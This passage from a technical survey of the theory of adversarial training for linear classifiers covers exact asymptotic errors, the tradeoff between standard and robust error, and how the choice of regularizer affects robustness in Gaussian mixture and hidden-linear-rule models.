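The behavior of the weights just before they vanish helps to explain this rise. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training samples, which estimates μ. Its length is √(V² + 1/α) in the proportional limit. For a loss that is smooth at zero, the weights vanish when ε reaches this length. When ε is slightly smaller, the weights are very short and all margins are close to zero, where the loss is almost linear. Training then gives every sample nearly equal influence, and the weights point along u, whereas the maximum-margin classifier depends mostly on the training inputs nearest the boundary. Averaging over all samples suppresses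 the noise better and gives a standard error of Φ(−V²/√(V² + 1/α)).

The table gives these errors for V = 1 and the budgets at which the curve starts to rise and ends.

| α | Maximum-margin standard error | Unchanged up to ε | Standard error when averaging | Weights vanish at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.0% | 1.29 | 28.2% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 0.77 | 24.0% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 28.2% | 0.33 | 20.7% | 1.22 |

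Averaging with half a sample per dimension is as accurate as the maximum-margin classifier with two.

As the budget of an ℓ∞ attack grows, standard accuracy falls while the data are separable, rises once they are not, and then falls again. The last turning point comes at smaller budgets as α grows. At α = 0.5, the data stay separable over the whole plotted range, so accuracy only falls. The late decline probably comes from soft-thresholding, which sets more weights to zero as the budget grows. Just before all the weights vanish, the classifier uses only the coordinate with the largest average, one out of 400, and is close to guessing. ℓ1 attacks produce a similar rise and fall.

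Taheri and colleagues get much the same results with the hinge loss, ℓ∞ attacks and a tiny ridge penalty. Small training budgets improve standard accuracy at moderate α, but adversarial training reduces it at large α. For test budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, the training budget that minimizes robust error is typically larger than the test budget and falls as α grows. With more data, the robust error approaches the lowest possible value.

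Neither paper finds double descent in this model. Both errors fall steadily as α grows, although Taheri and colleagues see a second sharp drop just after the data stop being separable. The least-squares peak comes from very long weight vectors, whose length does not affect a classifier's predictions. Double descent can still occur in classification, for example when the model is trained on only some of the relevant coordinates.

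### Linear losses, and when more data hurts

Some of the work on this mixture replaces the logistic or hinge loss with the linear loss −y⟨x,θ⟩, which gives an explicit formula for the trained weights. The linear loss counts every sample equally, whereas the logistic and hinge losses give little or no weight to samples with a wide margin. With the linear loss, training depends on the data only through the average u of yx, and it has no separable regime. Under ℓ2 attacks, if the length of the weights is limited, they point along u for every ε below ‖u‖₂. Adversarial training then changes neither the standard nor the robust error, while with the other losses it moves the weights toward u only as ε becomes large.

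Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use a linear loss and ℓ∞ attacks to argue that more training data can make a robust model worse. They keep the dimension fixed and restrict each weight to [−W, W]. Training then maximizes uⱼθⱼ − ε|θⱼ| separately for each coordinate j. They measure performance by the average linear loss on unperturbed inputs, not by the misclassification rate.

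They report that more data always lowers the test loss when ε is small and eventually raises it when ε is at least as large as every coordinate of μ. For ε slightly below these coordinates, they report that the test loss falls, rises and then falls again. This last result rests on an error in their formula, which gives a coordinate the weight −W·sign(uⱼ) when |uⱼ| is below ε. That weight makes uⱼθⱼ − ε|θⱼ| negative, while a weight of zero would make it zero. Dobriban and colleagues, who limit the Euclidean length of the weights instead, correctly obtain the soft-thresholded u, which is zero for such coordinates. With the corrected weights, the test loss falls steadily with more data whenever ε is below every coordinate of μ.

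The result for strong attacks still holds after the correction. In one dimension with mean 1, standard deviation 2 and ε = 1.2, the expected trained weight is 0.32W with one sample, 0.41W with four, 0.16W with 100 and 0.02W with 400. With few samples, noise often pushes the average beyond ±1.2, more often on the correct side, so the model learns something useful. With many samples, the average settles near 1 and the weight goes to zero. The weight also goes to zero with any other convex, decreasing loss, because no linear classifier can resist an ℓ∞ attack larger than every coordinate of μ.

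Min and colleagues also simulated other losses. When they trained and tested a one-dimensional classifier with an adjustable threshold on the misclassification rate, with the mean and standard deviation both equal to 1, the test loss did rise and then fall with more data for ε between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, in two dimensions with μ = (1, 1), the test loss was already rising with more data at ε = 0.7. A rising hinge loss need not mean more misclassified inputs, because it also depends on the length of the weights. By symmetry, unlimited data would make the support vector machine's weights point along μ, the most accurate direction.

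Dobriban and colleagues compare the two losses in five dimensions, with every coordinate of μ equal to 0.5. As the sample grows, the gap between robust and standard error stays large with the linear loss but shrinks with the hinge loss. For ε below 0.5, the classifier's direction converges to that of μ with either loss, so the difference is a finite-sample effect.

### The best tradeoff at a fixed sample ratio

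Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what the best possible tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy is at a fixed α, and whether some form of adversarial training achieves it for every test budget.

For equally common classes and the means in their own simulations, Bayes' rule and the results for known means together give an answer. Let the coordinates of μ be independent Gaussian draws with variance V²/d. Given the training data, μ is again Gaussian, and its mean is

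m = u / (1 + 1/(αV²))

Given what the learner knows, a new input then comes from a mixture with known means ±m and equal variance in all directions. The theorems of Dobriban and colleagues apply to this mixture.

For ℓ2 attacks, the best classifier uses m, or equivalently u, as its weights, whatever the test budget. Simple averaging therefore minimizes both standard and robust error at every α, with no tradeoff between them. Adversarial training approaches this optimum as ε rises to the value at which the weights vanish. Taheri and colleagues note that a single training budget minimizes the robust error for all ℓ2 test budgets, since the error depends on the trained weights only through their angle with μ. They also prove that with unlimited data and V = 1, every training budget from 0 to 1 reaches the lowest possible robust error for every test budget in the same range, so no tuning is needed.

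For ℓ∞ attacks, the best linear classifier soft-thresholds m at ε_test, which gives the same direction as soft-thresholding u at

ε_test·(1 + 1/(αV²))

Adversarial training with a linear loss and weights of limited Euclidean length does exactly this if its training budget has this value. The best training budget depends on the attacker's. With two samples per dimension and V = 1, it is 1.5 times the attacker's, and this factor falls to 1 as the amount of data grows without limit. Taheri and colleagues saw the same pattern with the hinge loss. At α = 2 and ε_test = 0.5/√d, the classifier trained with the best budget has a standard error of 22.4% and a robust error of 31.8%, compared with 20.7% and 33.8% for plain averaging. Smaller training budgets give the rest of the frontier between these two points.

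These answers depend on μ being drawn from a Gaussian and on the variance being equal in all directions. For instance, if most coordinates of μ are zero, m is no longer a multiple of u, and a learner that uses this fact can do better than averaging.

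## Classification when a hidden linear rule sets the labels

In the hidden-linear-rule model, the inputs come from a single Gaussian, and an unknown weight vector θ₀ determines their labels. The true boundary passes through the center of the Gaussian. With unit variance in every direction, 38% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary, compared with only 6% in a mixture whose means are a distance V = 2 from the boundary.

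If the labels contain no noise, θ₀ classifies every input correctly, which no classifier can do for overlapping Gaussians. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can still flip θ₀'s predictions on 38% of inputs. These perturbations also change the correct label, but the flipped predictions count towards the robust error anyway.

### Three numbers that determine the errors

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis derived exact limits for this model in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, first posted in 2020. Tanner and colleagues then treated correlated inputs with a ridge penalty, and Vilucchio and colleagues allowed any convex penalty that is a sum over the individual weights. The formulas below follow the last of these papers.

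The input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The coordinates of θ₀ are independent draws with variance ρ, so the true score ⟨x,θ₀⟩/√d also has variance ρ. The label is the sign of this score after adding Gaussian noise of variance τ². The training loss is convex and never increases with the margin. In the proportional limit, both errors depend on the trained weights θ through three summary statistics:

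- m = ⟨θ₀,θ⟩/d, the alignment with the true weights,
- q = ‖θ‖₂²/d, the squared length,
- P = (1/d)·Σⱼ|θⱼ|^p\*, the size in the dual norm.

Here p\* is the exponent of the dual norm. For ℓ2 attacks it is 2, so P equals q. For ℓ∞ attacks it is 1, and P is the average absolute weight.

These statistics enter the errors in two combinations. The first is the correlation between the model's output and the noisy true score:

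c = m / √((ρ + τ²)·q)

The second is the normalized attack size, which is the number of standard deviations by which the attacker can shift the model's output:

a = ε‖θ‖_dual/‖θ‖₂ = ε·d^(1/p\* − 1/2)·P^(1/p\*)/√q

The power of d cancels the scaling of the budget with the dimension. The errors are

- standard error = arccos(c)/π
- boundary error = 2·∫₀ᵃ Φ(cν/√(1 − c²))·φ(ν) dν

where φ is the standard normal density, and the robust error is their sum.

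Without label noise, the true boundary and the model's boundary are two planes through the origin that meet at an angle of arccos(c). The model errs on inputs that lie between them. Because the input distribution is the same in every direction, these inputs make up a fraction arccos(c)/π of the total, which gives the arccosine term. In the integral, ν is the size of the model's output in standard deviations. The attacker can flip the prediction if ν is less than a, and Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)) is the probability that the prediction was right before the attack. The factor 2 accounts for both positive and negative outputs.

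### An example with a normalized attack size of 0.5

The table evaluates these formulas for unit signal (ρ = 1), no label noise and a = 0.5.

| Correlation c | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 19.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.75 | 23.0% | 23.3% | 46.3% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 28.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

As the alignment improves, the standard error falls and the boundary error rises. The attacker can flip the prediction on every input whose output lies within 0.5 standard deviations of zero, and these always make up 38.3% of inputs. The boundary error includes only the ones that the model classified correctly before the attack, which rise from half of this group for an unaligned model to all of it for a perfectly aligned one.

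The standard error decreases with the cosine c of the angle between θ and θ₀, because the arccosine is a decreasing function. The boundary error increases with c, because Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)) increases with c for every positive ν. A remark in both the preprint and the published version of the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues reverses these two directions.

Label noise puts an upper limit on c. With τ = 0.5, even the true weights reach only c = 0.89, which gives a standard error of 14.8% and a robust error of 40.8%. The noise adds almost 15 percentage points to the standard error but only 2.5 to the robust error, because the attacker could already cause errors on most of the inputs whose labels the noise flips.

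### When standard and robust error conflict

The rise in boundary error offsets part of the gain from better alignment. Differentiating both formulas with respect to c shows how much: for each small drop in standard error, the boundary error rises by the fraction

1 − exp(−a² / (2(1 − c²)))

of that drop. For a = 0.5, this fraction is 12% at c = 0, 72% at c = 0.95 and more than 99% at c = 0.99. An already accurate classifier therefore gains almost no robustness from becoming more accurate. But the fraction never reaches 1, so better alignment always lowers the robust error if a stays the same.

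For ℓ2 attacks, a equals ε_test whatever the weights are, so the best-aligned classifier has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error.

For other attack norms, a depends on the shape of the weight vector, and a classifier can give up some alignment to reduce a. If the coordinates of θ₀ are standard normal draws and an ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 0.63/√d, the true weights have a = 0.5, no standard error and a robust error of 38%. Moving every weight toward zero by 0.5, and setting those smaller than 0.5 in magnitude to zero, lowers c to 0.95 and a to 0.38. The standard error rises to 10%, while the robust error falls to 31%. As in the mixture model, ℓ∞ attacks create a tradeoff between standard and robust error that ℓ2 attacks do not.

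In the plots in Vilucchio and colleagues' paper on consistent attacks, the errors of trained classifiers fall steadily as α grows. They are higher under ℓ2 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks with the same rescaled budget, ε·d^(1/p\* − 1/2) in the notation used here. If the weights look like Gaussian draws, P^(1/p\*)/√q is 1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.80 for ℓ∞ attacks, so an ℓ∞ attack is as harmful as an ℓ2 attack with a 20% smaller budget.

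### What the self-consistent equations balance

To predict the errors of adversarial training, we need the values of m, q and P that it produces. Vilucchio and colleagues obtain them from eight self-consistent equations. Four describe how the training samples influence the weights, and the other four describe how the weights respond.

As in regression, training moves the model's output on each sample from a Gaussian starting value, here with variance q, toward lower attacked loss. The output stops where the sample's pull (the slope of the loss) balances the resistance of the weights.

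Each weight θⱼ, in turn, settles where it minimizes

(V̂/2)·θⱼ² − (m̂·θ₀ⱼ + √q̂·ξⱼ)·θⱼ + λ|θⱼ|^r + P̂|θⱼ|^p\*

Here ξⱼ is a standard normal variable, and λ and r are the strength and exponent of the penalty. The term with m̂ draws the weight toward its true value, and the term with √q̂ adds noise from the finite sample. The last term comes from the attack and acts as a second penalty, in the dual of the attack norm. The table explains what each equation computes. (V here measures a sensitivity and is unrelated to the distance V in the mixture model.)

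| Quantity | What its equation computes |
|---|---|
| m̂ | the part of the samples' combined pull that points along θ₀ |
| q̂ | the total squared pull, which sets the size of the noise in each weight |
| V̂ | how quickly the pulls weaken as the outputs move |
| P̂ | how much the attacked loss rises when the dual norm grows |
| m | the alignment of the resulting weights with θ₀ |
| q | the mean square of the resulting weights |
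| V | how far the weights give way to a small extra pull |
| P | the resulting size in the dual norm |

The first four quantities depend on the last four, because a sample's pull depends on the model's output and on the damage the attacker can do. The last four depend on the first four through the minimization above. At the solution, the pulls determine weights that produce those same pulls. Without an attack, P̂ is zero and its penalty disappears.

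The linear loss −y⟨x,θ⟩ makes these equations easy to solve by hand. Take ρ = 1, noise-free labels, an ℓ2 attack and a ridge penalty. Every sample pulls with strength 1, whatever the model's output, so q̂ = α. The part of the pull along θ₀ is the average absolute score, so m̂ = α·√(2/π). All penalties are quadratic and shrink every weight by the same factor, which leaves the direction unchanged. The correlation is therefore

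c = m̂/√(m̂² + q̂) = 1/√(1 + π/(2α))

This classifier points along the average of yx over the training samples, as in the mixture model, and its errors do not depend on the training budget. With two samples per dimension, c is 0.75 and the standard error is 23%.

### Budget, loss and amount of data

With the logistic or hinge loss, the training budget does matter. Consider again ℓ2 attacks and noise-free labels with ρ = 1, now without a penalty on the weights. A linear classifier can then always separate the training data, since θ₀ does. Separating them under attack is harder: as the sample grows, some inputs fall within ε of any boundary that fits the rest. The argument that gave the robust separability threshold for the mixture gives

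α\* = max over k of (1 − k²) / E[(ε − k|s| − √(1 − k²)·g)₊²]

where s and g are independent standard normal variables and k is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ₀. The threshold is infinite for ε = 0, 3.9 for ε = 0.25, 1.8 for ε = 0.5 and 0.71 for ε = 1.

Below the threshold, adversarial training returns the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, for the same reason as in the mixture model. Above the threshold, the weights are finite and shrink as ε grows, until they reach zero at ε = √(2/π + 1/α). Just below this value of ε, they point along the average of yx, as with the linear loss. The table gives the standard error at both ends of this range.

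| α | Maximum-margin standard error | Unchanged up to ε | Standard error when averaging | Weights vanish at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.26 | 34% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.79 | 29% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.45 | 23% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.86 |

When a hidden linear rule sets the labels, a budget just below the one at which the weights vanish makes the classifier less accurate than the maximum-margin classifier, although it made it more accurate in the mixture model. For large α, the maximum-margin error falls like 0.50/α and the averaging error only like 0.40/√α, so the ratio between them grows with more data.

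The reason is that the maximum-margin classifier depends mostly on the inputs near the boundary, while averaging gives them no more influence than any others. In the mixture, noise has nearly cancelled the signal in these inputs, so a classifier that relies on them fits noise. With a noise-free hidden rule, they are the most informative inputs because they show most precisely where the label changes. Label noise weakens the maximum-margin classifier's advantage because the labels nearest the boundary are the most likely to be wrong.

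With ten samples per dimension and ε_test = 0.5, replacing the maximum-margin classifier with averaging raises the standard error by about 7 percentage points but the robust error by only about 1, from 38.3% to 39.5%. The robust error rises less because most of the newly misclassified inputs lie so close to the boundary that the attacker could already flip them. More data cannot bring the robust error below 38.3% at this attack budget, because the true weights themselves have that robust error.

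## Data covariance, attack norm and the choice of regularizer

In the exact results so far, the inputs mostly varied equally in every direction, and the attacker could perturb every coordinate equally easily. When some features vary more than others, or are easier to attack, training can protect some directions more than others. An explicit penalty on the weights also affects which directions the classifier relies on.

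### The block feature model

Tanner and colleagues keep the hidden linear rule but divide the input coordinates into blocks. Each block has an input variance v, a mean squared true weight t, and two numbers A and D that set how easily the attacker can perturb it at test time and in training, respectively. A test-time perturbation δ must satisfy Σⱼ δⱼ²/Aⱼ ≤ ε_test², so the attacker can move coordinates with a larger A further. Such a perturbation can change the score ⟨x,θ⟩/√d by at most ε_test·√(Σⱼ Aⱼθⱼ²/d). Training uses the same constraint with D in place of A and its own budget ε, so a larger D gives a block more protection.

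Two measures describe the features:

- The usefulness is the average of y⟨x,θ₀⟩/√d, which is how strongly the true score goes with the label.
- The robustness is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation, so it equals the usefulness minus ε_test·√(Σⱼ Aⱼθ₀ⱼ²/d).

Both measures also apply to a single block. In the plots of Tanner and colleagues, which match simulations in 1,000 dimensions, usefulness mainly determines the standard error that remains when data is plentiful, and robustness mainly determines the boundary error.

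Their self-consistent equations show how protection works. With the quantities m̂, q̂, V̂ and P̂ from the previous section and a ridge penalty λ, each trained weight behaves like

θⱼ = (m̂·v·θ₀ⱼ + √(q̂·v)·ξⱼ) / (λ + V̂·v + P̂·D)

where ξⱼ is standard normal noise. As the sample ratio α grows, m̂, V̂ and P̂ grow in proportion to α but the noise term only like √α. With unlimited data, the weights therefore point along

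θⱼ = θ₀ⱼ · v/(v + κD), with κ = P̂/V̂.

The number κ is zero without an attack and goes to infinity as the training budget approaches the value at which the weights vanish.

If there is only one block, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the classifier's direction does not change. Tanner and colleagues prove that in this case the training budget's effect on both errors is at most a constant divided by α, so it vanishes as α grows. That rate requires label noise. Without noise, the standard error at a fixed positive budget falls only as 1/√α, while that of the maximum-margin classifier falls as 1/α. The formula also shows that having several blocks does not guarantee a lasting effect from adversarial training, because all weights again shrink equally if D is proportional to v.

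### A two-block example

In one example, two blocks of equal size have the same usefulness, the labels are noise-free, and an attacker with ε_test = 0.2 can perturb all coordinates equally easily (A = 1).

| | Robust block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance v | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean square of true weights t | 1 | 10 |
| Usefulness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The fragile block's inputs vary little, so the true rule needs large weights to use them, and these weights amplify the attack. The block's robustness is negative, which means that an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can make its contribution favor the wrong label on average.

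With unlimited data, only the relative size of the weights on the two blocks matters. The table uses the true weights on the robust block and r times the true weights on the fragile block.

| r | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.4 | 12.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.2 | 18.7% | 10.4% | 29.1% |
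| 0 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% |

The robust error is lowest near r = 0.4. Ignoring the fragile block is only slightly better than giving it full weight, because the block carries half of the information about the label. The best r also depends on the test budget. At ε_test = 0.1 it is about 0.7, and r = 0.4 gives a robust error of 19.7%, worse than the 18.5% of the true weights.

### Uniform and targeted protection

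Tanner and colleagues compare three ways of distributing a fixed total of protection: evenly, mostly on the robust features, or mostly on the fragile ones. At the same training budget, giving the fragile features more protection raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error, so the robust error can rise or fall.

In the example, the formula for the weights gives

r = (1 + κ·D_robust) / (1 + 10κ·D_fragile)

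With uniform protection (D = 1 in both blocks), r falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the training budget grows, passing 0.4 at κ = 0.2. If the fragile block gets nine times as much protection as the robust one, r falls towards 0.01 and passes 0.4 at a smaller κ. Both methods therefore reach the same lowest robust error, 27.8%, and at a fixed budget they differ only in how far they have moved along the same curve. The reverse split, with nine times as much protection on the robust block, never brings r below 0.9 or the robust error below 34.6%. If the robust block gets more than ten times as much, r exceeds 1 and both errors rise.

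Uniform protection does well because an equal perturbation does more damage in low-variance directions. With three or more blocks, different defences no longer follow the same curve. Unless the attack is very strong, the most robust weights given unlimited data then have the form θ₀ⱼ·v/(v + κA), so the best defence has the same shape as the attack. Uniform protection is therefore the right choice against a uniform attacker, although one still has to tune its budget. On the image data sets CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, Tanner and colleagues found that protection worked well both when it was uniform and when it was inversely proportional to the variance.

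They also state a condition under which shifting protection between the two blocks lowers the robust error, and say that it always holds for small test budgets. This cannot be right, because the shift as printed raises the standard error, which equals the robust error at a test budget of zero. The signs appear to be reversed. In the example, extra protection for the fragile block helps only if the attacker is strong enough to justify a smaller r than training has already reached.

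### Directions that cost nothing to defend

The true weight θ₀ⱼ is zero in directions that don't affect the correct label. Training on a finite sample still gives the classifier a nonzero weight there that is entirely noise, and an attacker can exploit it like any other weight. A larger D shrinks this weight without removing any signal, so defending such a direction need not reduce accuracy.

Tanner and colleagues tested this with attacks concentrated either on directions orthogonal to θ₀ or on θ₀ itself, using training attacks of the same shape. In the orthogonal case, a large enough training budget brought the boundary error to zero, so the robust error equalled the standard error, even though the directions were orthogonal to θ₀ only on average. When the attack focused on θ₀, the robust error was lowest at an intermediate training budget, which has to be found by tuning.

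### Adding an explicit penalty

Tanner and colleagues show that adversarial training with a small budget approximates ordinary training with two added penalties on large weights, one proportional to √(Σⱼ Dⱼθⱼ²) and one to its square. Even when the ridge penalty is tuned to minimize standard error, that error still depends on the training budget.

Vilucchio and colleagues ask which kind of penalty works best. They add λ·Σⱼ|θⱼ|^r to the attacked training loss, where r is now the penalty's exponent. Setting r = 2 gives ridge regression's penalty, and r = 1 gives the ℓ1 penalty. Besides the ℓp attacks of the previous section, their equations cover attacks and quadratic penalties that weight some directions more than others. All their plots use the logistic loss, and the main ones use noise-free labels.

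The choice of penalty matters most when data are scarce. Many weight vectors then classify the whole training set correctly even under attack, and the penalty determines which of them training returns, however small λ is. The paper's main comparison falls in this regime, with one sample per dimension (α = 1) and ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.6/√d. By the previous section's threshold, such data remain robustly separable at ℓ2 budgets up to 0.79, and therefore at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.79/√d.

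For ℓ∞ attacks, the natural regularizer to try is the dual norm, ℓ1. With a weak ℓ1 penalty on separable data, the training budget does not affect the direction of the weights, for the same reason that ℓ2 attacks leave the ordinary maximum-margin direction unchanged. Training on clean inputs with a weak ℓ1 penalty would return the same classifier, so any gain in robustness in this regime comes from the penalty.

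### Why ℓ1 wins with very little data

Vilucchio and colleagues compare penalties with exponents r = 1, 2 and 3 under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.2/√d, tuning λ for each curve. At small α, the ℓ1 penalty gives the lowest robust error. The advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as α does only for r = 1.

They infer this from numerical fits, but there is also a short argument. With an ℓ1 penalty and an ℓ∞ attack, the training objective depends on θ only through its outputs on the n samples and its ℓ1 norm. Some solution then has at most n nonzero weights. A vector with n nonzero entries satisfies ‖θ‖₁ ≤ √n·‖θ‖₂, so an attack with budget ε/√d can shift the output by at most

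ε·√(n/d) = ε√α

standard deviations. This goes to zero as α does. The fits of Vilucchio and colleagues agree: the attack size falls like α to the power 0.51.

With a ridge penalty and very little data, the weights look like Gaussian noise spread over all coordinates, and the attack size stays at 0.80ε. At ε = 0.2, the boundary error then tends to 6.3%.

As α goes to zero, the standard error tends to 50% with every penalty, but faster with ℓ1. The alignment with the true weights falls roughly like α^0.91 with ℓ1 and like √α with the other penalties. In the limit, the robust error is 50% with ℓ1, which is no better than giving every input the same label, and 56% with ridge.

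Vilucchio and colleagues compare ℓ1 and ridge regularization over a range of attack budgets and sample ratios. They find that ℓ1 beats ridge by up to about 10 percentage points when the budget is large and data are scarce, and that ridge beats ℓ1 by up to about 4 points when the budget is small and data are plentiful. Some of the largest gains from ℓ1 occur where the ridge classifier is useless under attack. For instance, a classifier that averages yx over the training samples has a robust error of about 58% at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

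### How the best exponent moves with the budget

The results at α = 1 are more relevant in practice, because the robust errors there are roughly between 25% and 45%. As the ℓ∞ budget grows from 0.01/√d to 0.6/√d, the best exponent moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so neither ridge nor ℓ1 is best at intermediate budgets.

A calculation for very small α and dense Gaussian true weights shows why the change is gradual. Before the penalty acts, each coordinate receives a pull zⱼ that is mostly Gaussian noise with a little signal. A penalty with exponent r turns this pull into a weight of size |zⱼ|^(1/(r−1)). The table shows how this affects the attack size and the classifier's alignment with the true weights.

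| Exponent r | Alignment relative to ridge | Attack size divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

An exponent of 3 makes the weights more even, which is worse on both counts. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5 costs 8% of the alignment but makes the attack 28% weaker. The next step, to 1.25, costs much more alignment and so pays off only against a stronger attacker. To leading order, the robust error in this regime is

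1/2 + 0.40·(attack size) − 0.25·√α·(relative alignment)

At α = 0.1, an exponent of 1.5 therefore beats ridge once ε exceeds about 0.07, and an exponent of 1.25 beats 1.5 once ε exceeds about 0.21. This is consistent with the exact curves at the same α, where the best exponent falls from about 1.5 towards 1 as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

For other attacks, the best exponent moves towards that of the dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues tested ℓ_{3/2} attacks, whose dual norm has exponent 3, and found that the best exponent approaches 3 as the attack budget grows. For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm has exponent 2, which also suits the data without an attack.

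### Attacks that weight directions differently

For attacks on structured features, Vilucchio and colleagues measure a perturbation δ by √(δᵀSδ), so a large entry of S makes the corresponding direction hard to perturb. The dual norm is √(θᵀS⁻¹θ), and the matching penalty, λθᵀS⁻¹θ/2, shrinks weights most where the attacker can move furthest. One of their theorems uses S where this dual norm requires S⁻¹, and only S⁻¹ agrees with their definition of the attack and with the ranking of penalties in their plots.

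They use two blocks of features that are identical except that perturbations in the second count 2.5 times as much toward the attack budget. The dual-norm penalty, which uses S⁻¹, gives a lower robust error than ridge, and penalizing with S gives the highest. The differences grow with the budget. The ranking is again easy to calculate in the limit of very little data. With S normalized to an average entry of 1 and ε = 0.2, the robust error is 57.3% with the S⁻¹ penalty, 58.8% with ridge and 60.0% with S. These gaps are small, and all three classifiers do worse than always guessing the same class.

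### The argument from Rademacher complexity

The exact equations give the errors but do not make it obvious why one penalty performs better than another. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore add an argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. To compute it, one assigns each training input a random sign, finds the strongest correlation that any model in the class can achieve with these signs, and averages the result over the random signs. A class that fits random signs well can also overfit real labels.

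For every linear classifier in a class, with probability at least 1 − η,

robust error ≤ robust training error + 2C + 3·√(log(2/η)/(2n))

where the training error counts samples whose attacked margin is below 1, and C is the complexity of the class under attack. The average of n random signs is typically of size 1/√n, so the attack's uniform reduction of the margins adds little to the complexity:

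C ≤ (complexity without an attack) + (ε/(2√n))·(largest ‖θ‖_dual in the class)

A penalty that keeps the dual norm small thus limits the second term directly. To compare penalties fairly, fix θ and take the smallest class of each shape that contains it. With a dual-norm penalty, no vector in this class has a larger dual norm than θ. With any other shape, the class also contains vectors with a larger dual norm for at least some θ. For ℓ∞ attacks, the smallest ridge class containing θ includes vectors with an ℓ1 norm of √d·‖θ‖₂, which is about 1.25 times ‖θ‖₁ if the weights are Gaussian and far more if they are sparse.

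The bound holds for any data distribution, and Vilucchio and colleagues present it as a qualitative guide that may not be numerically tight. In the proportional limit, it is too weak to explain the exact results. Because the attack budget scales to keep ε‖θ‖_dual comparable to the model's typical output, the attack term shrinks to zero like 1/√n. With 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, a ridge class whose largest outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack that can shift them by 0.5, the attack adds half a percentage point to the bound, while the part without an attack adds about 200. Yet the exact calculations show differences of several percentage points between penalties.

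The bound also concerns only the gap between training and test error. A penalty can reduce this gap while raising the training error, so the bound does not determine the best exponent at a given budget or the point at which ℓ1 starts to outperform ridge.

### Sparse weights, tuning and shared eigenvectors

The shift in the best exponent from 2 to 1 depends on the true weights. Without an attack, dense Gaussian true weights favor ridge. Vilucchio and colleagues expect ridge to be best in this case because the data are Gaussian, but Gaussian inputs alone do not imply this. The theorem for ℓp attacks allows any distribution of independent true weights with finite variance. The paper does not specify which one the ℓp plots use, though a best exponent near 2 at tiny budgets suggests dense Gaussian weights.

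The results differ when the true weights are sparse. With the linear loss and two samples per dimension, a ridge penalty gives the average of yx, while an ℓ1 penalty with a limit on the weights' Euclidean length gives a soft-thresholded version of that average. Before thresholding, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.71/√d, and the threshold is 1.5/√d.

| True weights | Penalty | Standard error | Attack size divided by ε |
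|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | ridge | 23% | 0.80 |
| Dense Gaussian | ℓ1 | 33% | 0.30 |
| 5% nonzero, equal size | ridge | 23% | 0.67 |
| 5% nonzero, equal size | ℓ1 | 11% | 0.23 |

When the weights are dense, the ℓ1 penalty increases robustness but reduces accuracy. It improves both when the weights are sparse, so it is then the better choice even without an attacker. No estimator can recover continuous weights exactly at a finite α, but some can recover sparse or discrete weights, as Vilucchio and colleagues note in their paper on consistent attacks.

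The strength of the penalty seems to matter less. At α = 0.1, the best exponent moved in qualitatively the same way when λ was fixed at 10⁻⁴ instead of tuned. This makes sense on separable data, where even a weak penalty determines the direction of the weights. The tuned curves assume that λ is chosen using the exact test error, which in practice one must estimate from held-out data.

For direction-weighted attacks, the theorems assume that the matrices describing the inputs, the true weights, the attack and the penalty share the same eigenvectors. Each direction then has its own variance, attack weight and penalty, as in the block model. A uniform ℓ2 attack is always compatible with this assumption, because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. An attack on selected pixels usually violates it, because images vary mainly along patterns spread over many pixels. An intermediate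 step of the proof still uses the full matrices, so the assumption may be a convenience rather than something the method requires.

The plots also favor the dual-norm penalty because their two blocks matter equally for the label. If the true weights have larger variance in some directions, a penalty chosen for accuracy should be weaker in those directions. This can conflict with the S⁻¹ penalty, which is stronger in directions where the attacker can move further.

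The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026 adds several checks, including a sweep over nine penalty matrices, in which the robust error falls as the penalty moves from S to S⁻¹. It also adds a test on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, where the ℓ1 penalty is best against ℓ∞ attacks, as the theory predicts. But the plotted errors are at most about 1.2% and come from 1,000 test images, so the comparison depends on about a dozen misclassified images. The published version also corrects the scaling of the budget for direction-weighted attacks, which stays constant as d grows rather than shrinking like 1/√d. Vilucchio and colleagues wrote in the October 2024 preprint that the dual norm can bring "significant" benefits, but they removed the word "significant" from the published version.

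## More parameters than data: interpolation and random features

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so it cannot show how model size alone affects robustness. Enlarging the model adds input coordinates, each with another true weight to estimate, so both the model and the difficulty of the problem grow with d/n.

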